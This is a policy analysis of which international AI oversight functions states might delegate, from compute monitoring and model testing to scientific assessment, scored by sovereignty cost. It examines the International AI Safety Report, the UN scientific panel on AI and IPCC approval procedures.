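# Which AI oversight functions states will hand to international bodies, ranked by the cost to their sovereignty

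## The oversight functions and what it means to hand one to an international body

International oversight of artificial intelligence means governments supervising advanced AI together, or letting a body outside any one state do part of the supervising for them. Proposals range from a shared scientific report to an agency whose permission a company would need before training a new model. Writers often group them all under one name, such as "global AI governance" or "an IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. But the proposals differ greatly in what a state would give up. A government that helps fund a report gives up money and some staff time. If it admits foreign inspectors to a data centre, it gives up secrecy, and if it has to wait for foreign permission, it gives up the power to make that decision itself.

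To judge how far international oversight can go, we need to know which functions states have already accepted and which they seem unlikely to accept unless a crisis changes their minds. We have to consider each function separately to answer either question usefully, because a government can agree to "international testing" and mean any of several very different things.

### How developers make and release a frontier model

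A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term has no settled boundary, so lawmakers have used numerical thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer.

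Those calculations run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units, which developers install by the thousand in data centres. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the processing they do, and engineers measure the processing used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

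In a training run, developers feed the model enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, called weights, whenever it makes a mistake. The first phase, pre-training, uses the most computing power and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The resulting weights are a very large set of numbers, and for practical purposes they are the model. Anyone who copies them and has the chips to run them gets the result of the training without paying for it.

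Developers then refine the model with smaller datasets and rewards for good answers, testing it between rounds until they are satisfied with the results. They add filters and other software and put the system to use, sometimes only among their own staff (internal deployment). When they release a model to the public, they either keep the weights on their own servers and sell access (a closed model) or publish the weights for anyone to download (an open model), after which nobody can recall the copies.

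Outsiders could monitor this path at several points. Inspectors can count chips, and they could monitor a training run, which draws power and occupies machines for weeks. Examiners can test a finished model before its public release, and after release its failures may be discovered in other countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers currently know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models, and least of all about models in internal use. Some of that secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets.

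An outsider could also intervene, and one government already has. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American developer, that it needed a licence to provide two of its models to any foreign person. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that the company saw no way to comply except by shutting both models down for everyone, and that they stayed offline for 18 days. So a national government can stop a model, and when this one did, people in every other country lost access too.

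Recent gains in AI ability have come increasingly from refinement after pre-training and from extra processing when a model is used, so limiting the size of training runs constrains ability less than it once did. Developers have also learned to spread training across several data centres. Both changes weaken the functions that monitor chips and training runs but have little effect on those that examine finished models.

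### The functions

An oversight function is a distinct task in supervising this process. The table lists eight, roughly in the order they apply over a model's life, not by how hard each is to accept.

| Function | What outsiders would do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Compute monitoring | Keep track of where AI chips are and whether their owners use them for large training runs | Before and during training |
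| On-site inspection | Visit data centres or laboratories to check what their owners have declared | Mostly before and during training |
| Approval of training runs | Give or withhold permission to start or continue a run | Before and during training |
| Access to weights | Examine or hold the numbers that make up the model | After training |
| Access to unreleased models | Put questions and tasks to a model that the public cannot yet use | Between training and release |
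| Shared test methods | Agree how to measure dangerous abilities, so that results from different countries are comparable | During testing |
| Incident notification | Receive word from another government when an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it | After training, including internal use |
| Scientific assessment | Review the evidence and state what experts agree and disagree on | Throughout |

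Access to unreleased models and access to weights get separate rows because an examiner who holds the weights could take the model away. An examiner who only sends questions to a model on the developer's own servers learns what it can do but keeps nothing except the answers.

The interim version of *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group formed in October 2023, has a longer list of fifteen "subfunctions", including joint research, training for officials and fair access to the technology's benefits. These three may matter more to many governments than anything in the table, but they cost money without letting foreigners inspect a laboratory or overrule its government. The Advisory Body also estimated that scientific assessment would take 6 to 12 months to set up and monitoring and verification 36 months, but it did not explain either figure.

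### Four arrangements under one name

The same interim list shows how easy it is to confuse a function with the powers of the body that performs it. The Advisory Body put schemes for sharing information, schemes for settling disputes and legal liability regimes under the single heading "enforcement". A state could join an information-sharing scheme and lose almost no sovereignty. Model testing illustrates the differences in powers well, because governments could organise it in four ways.

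States could simply consult one another. Officials from several countries would meet and describe how they test models for, say, the ability to break into computer networks, with no obligation to act on what they hear. The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommends a twice-yearly policy dialogue of this sort, in which governments would share good practice and, if they chose, accounts of serious incidents. Governments would not have to hand over models or test them.

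Governments could act in parallel, each testing models with its own staff and under its own law, perhaps by a method that all of them have agreed. AI safety institutes, some of which now go by other names, do this work. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, pointed out in July 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the main developers. A promise to test in parallel can be exact and even legally binding, but no third party checks that governments keep it, so they have to take each other's results on trust.

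States could set up a body that gathers and reports information. Accascina proposes a small standing evaluation unit at the United Nations, to which laboratories would extend the voluntary agreements they already honour in London and Washington. He complains that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, which leaves 191 states without the assurance that Britain and the United States have. Such a unit could conclude that a model was dangerous and publish the finding, but the developer and its home government would still decide what to do about it.

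States could also give a body the power to keep a model off the market if it fails a test. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the clearest recent example, a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a national standards body in the United States. Developers would at first show it their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the country. The examiners and tests might be the same in both phases, but a failure would block deployment only in the second. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

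Schwab and colleagues surveyed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, and found that almost none of the bodies charged with evaluating AI had the power to act on their findings. None of the twenty except the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. An international body that could block a model's release would therefore hold a power that most of these governments have not given their own officials.

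The four arrangements cannot be ranked simply by how intrusive they are, because what outsiders see and what they decide can vary separately. A body that only writes reports but holds a copy of the weights sees far more than one that approves models based on the developer's paperwork. National laws can also give a body's reports the force of decisions without changing the body itself. Suppose several large countries barred by law the sale of any model without a clean report from the UN unit. The unit's work would stay the same, but its reports would now determine whether a company could sell its product in those countries.

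How much access a testing agreement requires also depends on how much the states trust each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules. It identifies three difficulties with testing: making sure the examiners have the right model, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and ensuring that the tests measure what they claim to. Close allies can take the first on trust, but rivals have to check, because a government that wanted to cheat could submit a weaker model than the one it uses. An agreement to "test each other's models" might therefore have the same wording between Washington and London as between Washington and Beijing, yet require very different access.

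Published plans combine these arrangements differently. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would develop safeguard standards, carry out monitoring and inspections, and promote research and access to its benefits. It leaves prior approval of training runs to domestic regulation, which may at some point require it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, with mechanisms that would let an international Executive Council disable chips when nobody can verify that their owners comply. Politicians have tended to be vaguer. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 leaders asked UN members in September 2026 to explore a new institution. The leaders left most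 of its powers to later negotiation.

### Why a state would accept any of this

The companies that build the most capable models are mostly American or Chinese. Schwab and colleagues treat France and Canada as borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models but, by outside estimates, use too little compute to cross California's threshold. Every other government has to deal with models from companies that "it cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it.

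These governments have clear reasons to want international oversight. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* names four conditions that push states towards joint action. One country's AI can harm people in another; companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest; some governments lack the technical experts to supervise AI; and incompatible national rules create obstacles for everyone. A Mail & Guardian opinion article, *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), applies the first condition to Africa and the wider Global South, whose countries mostly use frontier models without producing any and may bear a disproportionate share of the fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Many of these countries have had no part in the discussion so far. The UN AI Advisory Body examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them.

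This interest is different from "AI sovereignty", a phrase now common in industrial policy. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for a range of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI infrastructure and its use, and concludes that almost no country could achieve full independence. AI sovereignty in this sense concerns reliance on foreign suppliers, while the sovereignty cost of an oversight function is what a state gives away by agreement: freedom to decide, secrecy, or control of its territory. A country that relies entirely on foreign models may have little AI sovereignty and still give up very little by handing over an oversight function. It may even gain if the agreement gives it some say over models that now reach it on terms set in Washington.

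The United States and China need a different reason, and the one usually given is assurance about each other's conduct. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint in frontier development is the rational choice for both. But a state that holds back while its rival secretly continues ends up worse off than if it had never agreed, so the argument works in practice only if each can find out what the other is doing. Compute monitoring and inspection are meant to provide that information. The Mail & Guardian article even counts the two governments' mistrust as a reason for internationally verified standards. But that mistrust is also a reason to keep foreign inspectors out, since an inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn a good deal about what it is training.

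*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a proposal for a new international AI organisation, predicted that states would at first be reluctant to delegate authority over a technology so close to national security. It also argued that strong collective oversight would probably be indispensable in the long run, because the shifts in power that AI could bring would give states a strong incentive to cheat. On that view, states would have to give up the most sovereignty in the same cases where oversight would be most useful to them.

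Some states would also give up much more sovereignty than others. A government with no frontier laboratory on its territory can agree to inspections of frontier laboratories and expose almost nothing of its own, so a hundred such signatures would be weak evidence that states accept inspection. Far more depends on what the United States and China will agree to, and on any other country that comes to host a frontier developer or a large share of AI chips.

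## How to score sovereignty cost

Political scientists and lawyers have long studied what states give up in international agreements, and their work supplies about half of a method for scoring sovereignty cost. Its main weakness for AI is that it measures an agreement's legal form, while some of the things a government could do with a frontier model have the highest sovereignty cost but need hardly any legal form.

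### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes how law-like an international arrangement is by three properties: obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation means a commitment legally binds the state, so other states can make legal claims if it breaks the commitment. Precision means the rules define unambiguously what conduct they require, allow or forbid. Delegation means states have given third parties authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

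Each property is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories made clear that it did not bind them.

Obligation is lowest when the parties expressly deny any intent to be bound. Recommendations and vague exhortations rank next, followed by duties with conditions and escape clauses, and then unconditional duties. Most arms control agreements fall short of unconditional duty because they let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". A treaty on frontier AI would probably need the same clause, so even "binding" approval of training runs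 might bind a government only until it decided that the stakes were too high.

Precision is harder to score because its effect on sovereignty depends on who interprets the rule. Abbott and colleagues contrast a fixed speed limit with a rule against reckless driving, which leaves someone to decide afterwards what counts as reckless. In most areas of international relations, no court or agency has that job, so vague rules protect governments by letting them decide what the rules mean, but where a body has the authority to interpret, vagueness gives it more power. At the 1998 Rome conference on the International Criminal Court, the United States wanted to avoid a broad delegation, so it pressed for exact definitions of each offence. By the same logic, a treaty against "unsafe" training runs would take very little sovereignty from a state if each government judged its own runs, and a great deal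 if a foreign agency judged them.

Abbott and colleagues grade delegation on two scales, one for settling disputes and one for making and carrying out rules. The first runs from pure political bargaining through mediation and arbitration to courts whose decisions bind the parties. The second runs from a forum for negotiations to binding regulations and central enforcement, with confidential monitoring near the bottom and monitoring with publicity somewhat higher. An AI inspectorate that published its findings but left every dispute to diplomats would be at the bottom of the first scale but higher on the second.

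Abbott and colleagues also list the eight combinations of high and low scores on the three dimensions, roughly from most to least legalized, but warn against treating the list as a strict order. They could not say in general whether a strong but vague obligation is more legalized than a weaker one with exact terms and an agency behind it. So the three dimensions do not fully rank even legal form, which is easier to measure than sovereignty cost.

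### Which kinds of delegation cost most

Abbott and Snidal (2000) did much to popularize the term "sovereignty costs" in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*. They use it very broadly, to cover a different outcome on a single issue, the loss of authority over a whole field of policy, and deeper encroachments on the state itself. They argue that states often choose softer legal forms partly because these infringe less on sovereignty.

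Delegation tends to raise sovereignty cost the most because the international body keeps making decisions after a state has signed. A government can estimate in advance what a fixed rule will require, but if it accepts a body with authority to decide, it must also accept decisions about cases nobody foresaw, made by officials with interests of their own. Hathaway (2007) even argues in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* that an agreement without delegation probably imposes little or no sovereignty cost.

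*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) defines international delegation as two or more states authorising an international body to make decisions or take actions, even if the decisions are not binding. The paper distinguishes eight types of authority, and the table adds a possible AI example of each.

| Type of authority | What the body may do | Possible example in AI oversight |
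|---|---|---|
| Legislative | Create or amend treaties, or issue binding directives | Add a prohibition that also binds members who voted against it |
| Adjudicative | Decide a dispute | Rule on whether a government broke an AI treaty |
| Regulatory | Fill gaps in existing obligations or interpret them | Revise the size above which a training run counts as large |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Check whether states comply, and act if they do not | Inspect a data centre |
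| Agenda-setting | Put proposals formally before members or their parliaments | Require governments to consider a draft law on model testing |
| Research and advice | Gather information and make recommendations | Write a joint scientific report |
| Policy implementation | Spend money and run programmes | Train officials in countries with few AI specialists |
| Redelegation | Pass authority on to another body | Hire a private laboratory to run tests |

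Approving individual training runs does not fit neatly into any of the eight categories. An approving body would apply a rule to a particular case, as a court does, but before any dispute had arisen. Bradley and Kelley do not claim that their list is complete, and they expect some uncertainty about which category a power belongs in.

A state is likely to lose the most decision-making power, in their judgement, where a body can make binding law without that state's ratification, and where a tribunal's rulings take direct effect in national courts. Monitoring and enforcement may also reduce a state's autonomy, particularly if foreigners enter its territory. Regulatory authority shifts less power. Advice takes no formal power away, but it gives the advisers a platform. In May 2006 the UN committee that monitors the convention against torture called on the United States to close the detention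 facility at Guantanamo Bay. The comment was not binding, but it received a lot of attention.

The same type of authority can reduce a state's sovereignty more or less, depending on how much control the state keeps over the body. Bradley and Kelley look at whether decisions are binding and enforceable, how closely members supervise the staff, who pays, what the voting rules are and how easily a member can leave. A state with a seat on the body can still be outvoted. Under the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, a majority of the parties present can send a fact-finding mission to a member state, which must then open the areas and installations it controls, with some exceptions.

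Sovereignty cost also depends on the subject matter. It is highest when states delegate authority over territory, relations with their own citizens, or security, the last because it concerns the state's survival. Frontier AI increasingly falls under security, so an arrangement that would be routine for food standards or air traffic may meet much more resistance when it covers a model that can find weaknesses in computer networks.

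The cost also depends on what a state would otherwise have done. The Dominican Republic and Iran could accept the same restrictions from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Bradley and Kelley point out that the sovereignty cost would be far higher for Iran, because the Dominican Republic has neither the ability nor the wish to build nuclear weapons. Sovereignty cost therefore has to be scored for a particular kind of state, and the scores below are for one that hosts a frontier developer.

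### What legal form misses

Suppose a government let one of its developers send a copy of a frontier model's weights to a foreign AI safety institute, under a two-page memorandum that either side could end at will. The memorandum would be non-binding, contain few exact terms, and give the institute no authority to interpret rules or settle disputes. It would score about as low on obligation, precision and delegation as a summit communiqué, even though a foreign government would now have a working copy of the model.

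Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave out such differences. They separate a rule's content and strictness from its legal form, and note that a non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty. Bradley and Kelley come closer to capturing them, since they consider subject matter and physical intrusion. But their definition requires at least two states and a body to which those states have granted authority, so it excludes a developer's voluntary arrangement with a foreign institute, such as Britain's current testing of American models.

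Three more dimensions fill most of the gap: exposure, reversibility and the final decision. They are this reference's own additions to the published framework.

Exposure is the information, systems or places that foreigners can see. It is low if they see only what is public or the state would willingly publish, and medium if they learn something sensitive but limited, such as how an unreleased model answers their questions. It is high if they get access to model weights, training methods or the inside of a working data centre.

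Reversibility is how much a state gets back when it leaves. Bradley and Kelley discuss how easily a state can withdraw from a delegation, but withdrawal ends only the agreement. Our imagined government could cancel its memorandum quickly, and the institute might promise to delete the weights. But nobody could prove that no copy remained.

The final decision is the power to determine what a state or its companies may do. It overlaps with delegation, but a state can give up either without the other. An agency can have wide authority to monitor and no authority to stop anything. If the United States and China each needed the other's consent before a large training run, each would lose the final decision over its own runs without delegating anything to an international body.

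A state can also lose the final decision to an international body without any change to that body. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, set up in the 1960s by two UN agencies, issues non-binding international food standards. A later World Trade Organization agreement turned them into presumptive rules, so a state that wants stricter regulation has to produce scientific evidence that it is necessary. Bradley and Kelley recount that the European Union lost a case about hormones in beef on this issue. A government that agrees to advisory AI standards should therefore consider which other agreements might later refer to them.

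### Three functions scored

The table scores three functions on all six dimensions. It assumes a scientific report by independent experts whom governments help choose, tests in which a foreign institute sends questions to a model on the developer's own servers, and a treaty under which an international body must approve every training run above a certain size. Scores measure cost, so "low" means the state gives up little. On reversibility, "low" means the state can easily undo the arrangement.

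| Dimension | Joint scientific report | Voluntary pre-release testing by a foreign institute | Binding approval of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low: no government has to accept the findings | Low: either side can stop at any time | High: the treaty forbids large runs without a permit |
| Precision | Low: the mandate asks for a review of the evidence and prescribes no conduct | Medium: the parties settle which model and which tests, but not what follows from a bad result | Medium: the size threshold is exact, but "acceptable risk" is not |
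| Delegation | Low: the experts only advise | Low: the institute does not interpret or enforce any rules between states | High: the body interprets the standard and applies it to each case |
| Exposure | Low: the experts rely mostly on published research | Medium: foreigners learn what the model can do, but never hold the weights | High: developers disclose their plans, and inspectors look for undeclared runs |
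| Reversibility | Low: the state can withdraw its support, although earlier reports remain public | Medium: access can end at once, but the examiners keep what they learned | Medium: the state can leave and resume training, but cannot recover lost months or disclosed plans |
| Final decision | Low: governments choose whether to act | Low: the developer and its own government decide on release | High: the body can forbid the run |

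Some of these scores are debatable. "Medium" may be too low for the exposure in pre-release testing if the tests show that a model can break into a kind of network that the home government uses and has not yet secured. The exposure from approval could be lower than "high" if close allies accepted each other's paperwork without inspections, but then they would have no independent way to find a run that a developer had failed to declare. Reversibility is probably the least certain score for approval, because a delay of a few months might matter little in one year and decide a commercial or military contest in another.

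The delegation in a scientific report scores low, but above zero. If a panel found that a country's leading developer had weak safeguards, it could embarrass the government and strengthen its domestic critics, much as the torture committee did in 2006. The score is low because the government could still ignore the finding, and the experts would have seen very little secret information.

### Why one number would mislead

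Adding the scores, with low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, can understate the sovereignty cost of a function that scores high on only a few criteria. The totals look sensible for the scientific report (6), voluntary testing (9) and binding approval (16). But the handover of weights under a two-page memorandum gets only 10, because it scores high for exposure and reversibility but low on the other four criteria.

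By contrast, a harmless treaty might oblige every government to send a secretariat each new AI law within 30 days of publication, and let the secretariat name governments that are late. Obligation and precision are high and delegation is perhaps medium, while the other three scores are low because the laws are already public and nobody can overrule them. The total is 11, which implies that a state would give up more sovereignty by reporting its published laws than by handing a foreign government its best model.

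Replacing the equal weights with better ones would solve only part of the problem. The labels "low", "medium" and "high" only rank exposure, so nothing justifies treating the step from low to medium as equal to the step from medium to high. Addition also lets a good score on one dimension compensate for a bad score on another. For example, a state that cannot tolerate foreign access to its model weights gains nothing from the agreement being voluntary.

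Precision sometimes moves the total in the wrong direction. If negotiators dropped the size threshold from the approval treaty and let the body stop any run it considered dangerous, the precision score would fall from medium to low and the total from 16 to 15. But the state would have given up more, because it could no longer tell which of its companies' runs were safe from a veto. Bradley and Kelley argue that, other things being equal, a precise mandate constrains the body that holds it.

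A more cautious rule is to omit precision and compare the other five scores one by one. One function has a higher sovereignty cost than another if it scores at least as high on all five and higher on at least one. By this rule, binding approval and the handover of weights both have a higher cost than voluntary testing, which has a higher cost than a scientific report.

But the rule cannot rank handing over weights against binding approval. Approval scores higher on obligation, delegation and the final decision, while a handover is harder to reverse. Which one a government would resist more depends on what it fears. A government worried mainly about espionage might prefer to wait for permits. One determined to stay ahead of a rival might rather share a model with an ally than let anyone stop its next one. The same problem arises with on-site inspection and approval based only on paperwork,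 because inspectors see more but the approving body decides more. Any single ranking of such pairs therefore depends on a judgement about governments' priorities.

### Earlier ways of sorting AI institutions

Earlier classifications of international AI bodies mostly sort them by purpose. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposes four bodies: a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, a collaborative to widen access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews existing proposals and finds seven models, including bodies that build scientific consensus, coordinate policy, enforce standards or restrictions, and distribute benefits.

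These categories are useful for designing an institution, but a single category can contain very different sovereignty costs. The standards organisation that Ho and colleagues describe might only publish recommendations, or it might also monitor whether states follow them. For a state with frontier laboratories, that difference could matter more than the difference between two of the four bodies.

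*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* starts from the reasons for joint action, such as harm that crosses borders. A strong reason does not determine the sovereignty cost, since governments could respond to cross-border harm by exchanging messages or by admitting inspectors. The UN AI Advisory Body's estimates of how long each function would take to set up are a somewhat better guide to that cost. They put monitoring well after scientific assessment, as a ranking by sovereignty cost probably would, but a long setup time may reflect a shortage of engineers as easily as states' reluctance to admit them.

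*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* divides tasks by who should perform them, which makes its method the closest to the one used here. If an international body handled inspection and national governments handled approval, a state would accept high exposure but keep the final decision.

### Whether delegation is a loss at all

Hathaway disputes that delegation is usually a loss of sovereignty, as this section has assumed so far. She treats sovereignty as a set of properties: the authority to govern, the supremacy of that authority, its independence, and its hold over a territory. She argues that a state uses its authority when it consents to a delegation, which substantially narrows the conflict between sovereignty and international law. Many delegations also let states achieve what they could not achieve alone, which strengthens their authority over the longer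 term.

Bradley and Kelley likewise find the term "sovereignty costs" potentially misleading. The capacity to make binding agreements is a recognised attribute of sovereignty, and cooperation can help a government control what crosses its borders. A country that depends on foreign models could gain more from even one vote among many in an international body than it loses in independence.

The objection is right about the balance of gains and losses, but the scores describe only the losses, so a state may still gain overall from an agreement with a high score. Bradley and Kelley expect cooperation on security to be difficult and think its benefits can be correspondingly large. The losses still need separate treatment because they often come sooner and are more certain than the gains. A state that opens its data centres exposes them on the first day, while the restraint it hopes for from its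 rivals depends on what they do for years afterwards.

Consent also covers less than the objection suggests. A government that joins a body consents to its procedure but may later lose a vote on a case it did not foresee. Hathaway accepts that delegation and sovereignty can conflict, but she disagrees with critics who assume they nearly always do.

Under her narrower definition of sovereignty costs, which emphasises lost autonomy, the memorandum that sends weights abroad would be highly unlikely to involve any sovereignty cost, because it delegates nothing. One can reserve the word "sovereignty" for authority in this way, but the result is awkward for AI, because a government deciding whether to sign would still have to count the lost secrecy separately.

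## Joint scientific assessment in the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Governments have set up two international efforts to review the evidence on AI and report where experts agree and disagree. The International AI Safety Report came out of a summit in Britain in 2023. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a United Nations body whose members took office in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Supporting either should take very little sovereignty from a state, yet in 2026 the United States declined to back either.

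### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

The governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted a shared review of the science. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's project notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat, and the British Crown owns the text.

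The original rules, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. Governments that attended the summit each nominate someone to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If the advisers cannot agree, the chair decides, and an adviser who still objects can have the disagreement recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

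Britain wrote those rules for the first report, and the second followed much the same pattern. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the advisers gave "technical feedback only" and the writing team had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A government can therefore nominate an adviser without having to defend the writers' conclusions.

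The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed an advisory panel nominated by 30 governments, the UN, the European Union and the OECD. The 2026 edition lists the same three organisations and 29 countries, including China, India and Saudi Arabia but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department, which was named in the 2025 edition, gave no reason. The United States may have disliked the content, or it may have been leaving international arrangements generally, as it left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026.

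By refusing, the US government lost its adviser's seat and a chance to add a footnote, but this had little effect on the work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the 2026 report, and researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped to write it.

### How the UN panel came about

The UN panel has a more formal basis, General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It provides for 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing research and must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. They may also publish briefs on particular themes. The resolution gives them no power to demand documents from companies or governments.

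The resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI, so the panel's first report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. This spares governments an outside assessment of the uses of AI they probably most want to keep secret.

Governments also kept some control over the panel's future. Its secretariat can use only existing UN resources and voluntary donations, and the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at the session opening in September 2027.

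The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, held an open call for members. According to *Statement by the Secretary-General*, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. The resolution barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or employer. The 40 members include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian.

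The United Nations describes the August 2025 resolution creating the panel as adopted by consensus. But when the list of members came before the General Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against, the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members were not recorded as voting or abstaining. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*.

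The panel first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that science offers no guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions. The report reflects a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

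### Line-by-line approval in the climate panel

Governments have much more control over the best-known international scientific assessment, that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its member governments endorse its reports in three ways (IPCC, 2024). They accept the full scientific report without going through each line, adopt synthesis reports section by section, and approve the Summaries for Policymakers line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted them. A sentence stays in a summary only if the participating governments agree to it.

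Governments use this power. In 2023, delegates from 195 nations spent a week negotiating the summary of the synthesis report that concluded the sixth assessment. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the summary's message. EcoWatch relied on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the only news outlet with access to the talks.

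Line-by-line approval lowers the sovereignty cost of an assessment because a government can block an unwelcome sentence before publication. It also weakens the assessment's independence, since readers cannot easily tell whether a cautious phrase reflects the evidence or a delegation's objections. The climate panel limits this problem by requiring the report's authors to keep the summary consistent with the underlying report. Governments may not rewrite that report line by line, so readers can compare the two.

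Approval also constrains governments, but only after publication. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that it makes member states active participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of the content. A government that has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few academics.

| Assessment | Who has the last word on the text | What a government can do about an unwelcome finding | How easily it can disown the finding later |
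|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and writing team | Object through its adviser | Easily, because the report does not claim to represent governments |
| UN panel on AI | The 40 members | Give its views when the co-chairs update the General Assembly, up to twice a year | Easily, for the same reason |
| IPCC Summary for Policymakers | Member governments, in consultation with the authors | Withhold agreement to the sentence | With difficulty, because governments approved it |

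The UN could have given governments more control. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed an Advisory Council that could revise the panel's wording by a two-thirds majority and would approve the final report, partly to encourage political buy-in. The resolution includes no such council. Even with a council filled by governments, a two-thirds rule would have protected large groups of states from unwelcome findings, but not a state as isolated as the United States was in February 2026.

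Governments also let the panel write its own rules. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that in the climate panel and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides how to prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. In the AI panel, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs make those decisions.

### Why the function takes so little sovereignty

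Both AI assessments fit the low scores given earlier to a joint scientific report, because they rely mostly on published evidence and cannot bind governments.

In Bradley and Kelley's classification of international delegation, the UN panel has authority only for research and advice. The International AI Safety Report may not count as international delegation, since one government commissioned it and its chair is ultimately responsible for it.

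The two differ most in how a state can leave. The United States withdrew from the International AI Safety Report by declining to support the new edition. It cannot leave the UN panel this way, because the General Assembly created the panel, which continues whether or not a particular member approves. Washington can refuse to fund the panel or cooperate with it, but it cannot recall the two American members, who have promised not to take instructions from any government. The UN panel therefore intrudes slightly more on a state's sovereignty than the British-run report does, although it imposes nothing on an unwilling government beyond a publication.

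### The objections and the replies

At the February vote, the American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer reports that the representative, Lovelace, also refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent.

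The part of the objection about ceding authority over AI is weak, because the panel has none. The complaint about how members were selected is somewhat stronger. The UN held an open call, published its criteria and had three bodies review the candidates, but the General Assembly voted on a finished list of 40 names as a whole, so governments had little say over individual members. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it suspected that the Russian member's links to state institutions created a conflict of interest.

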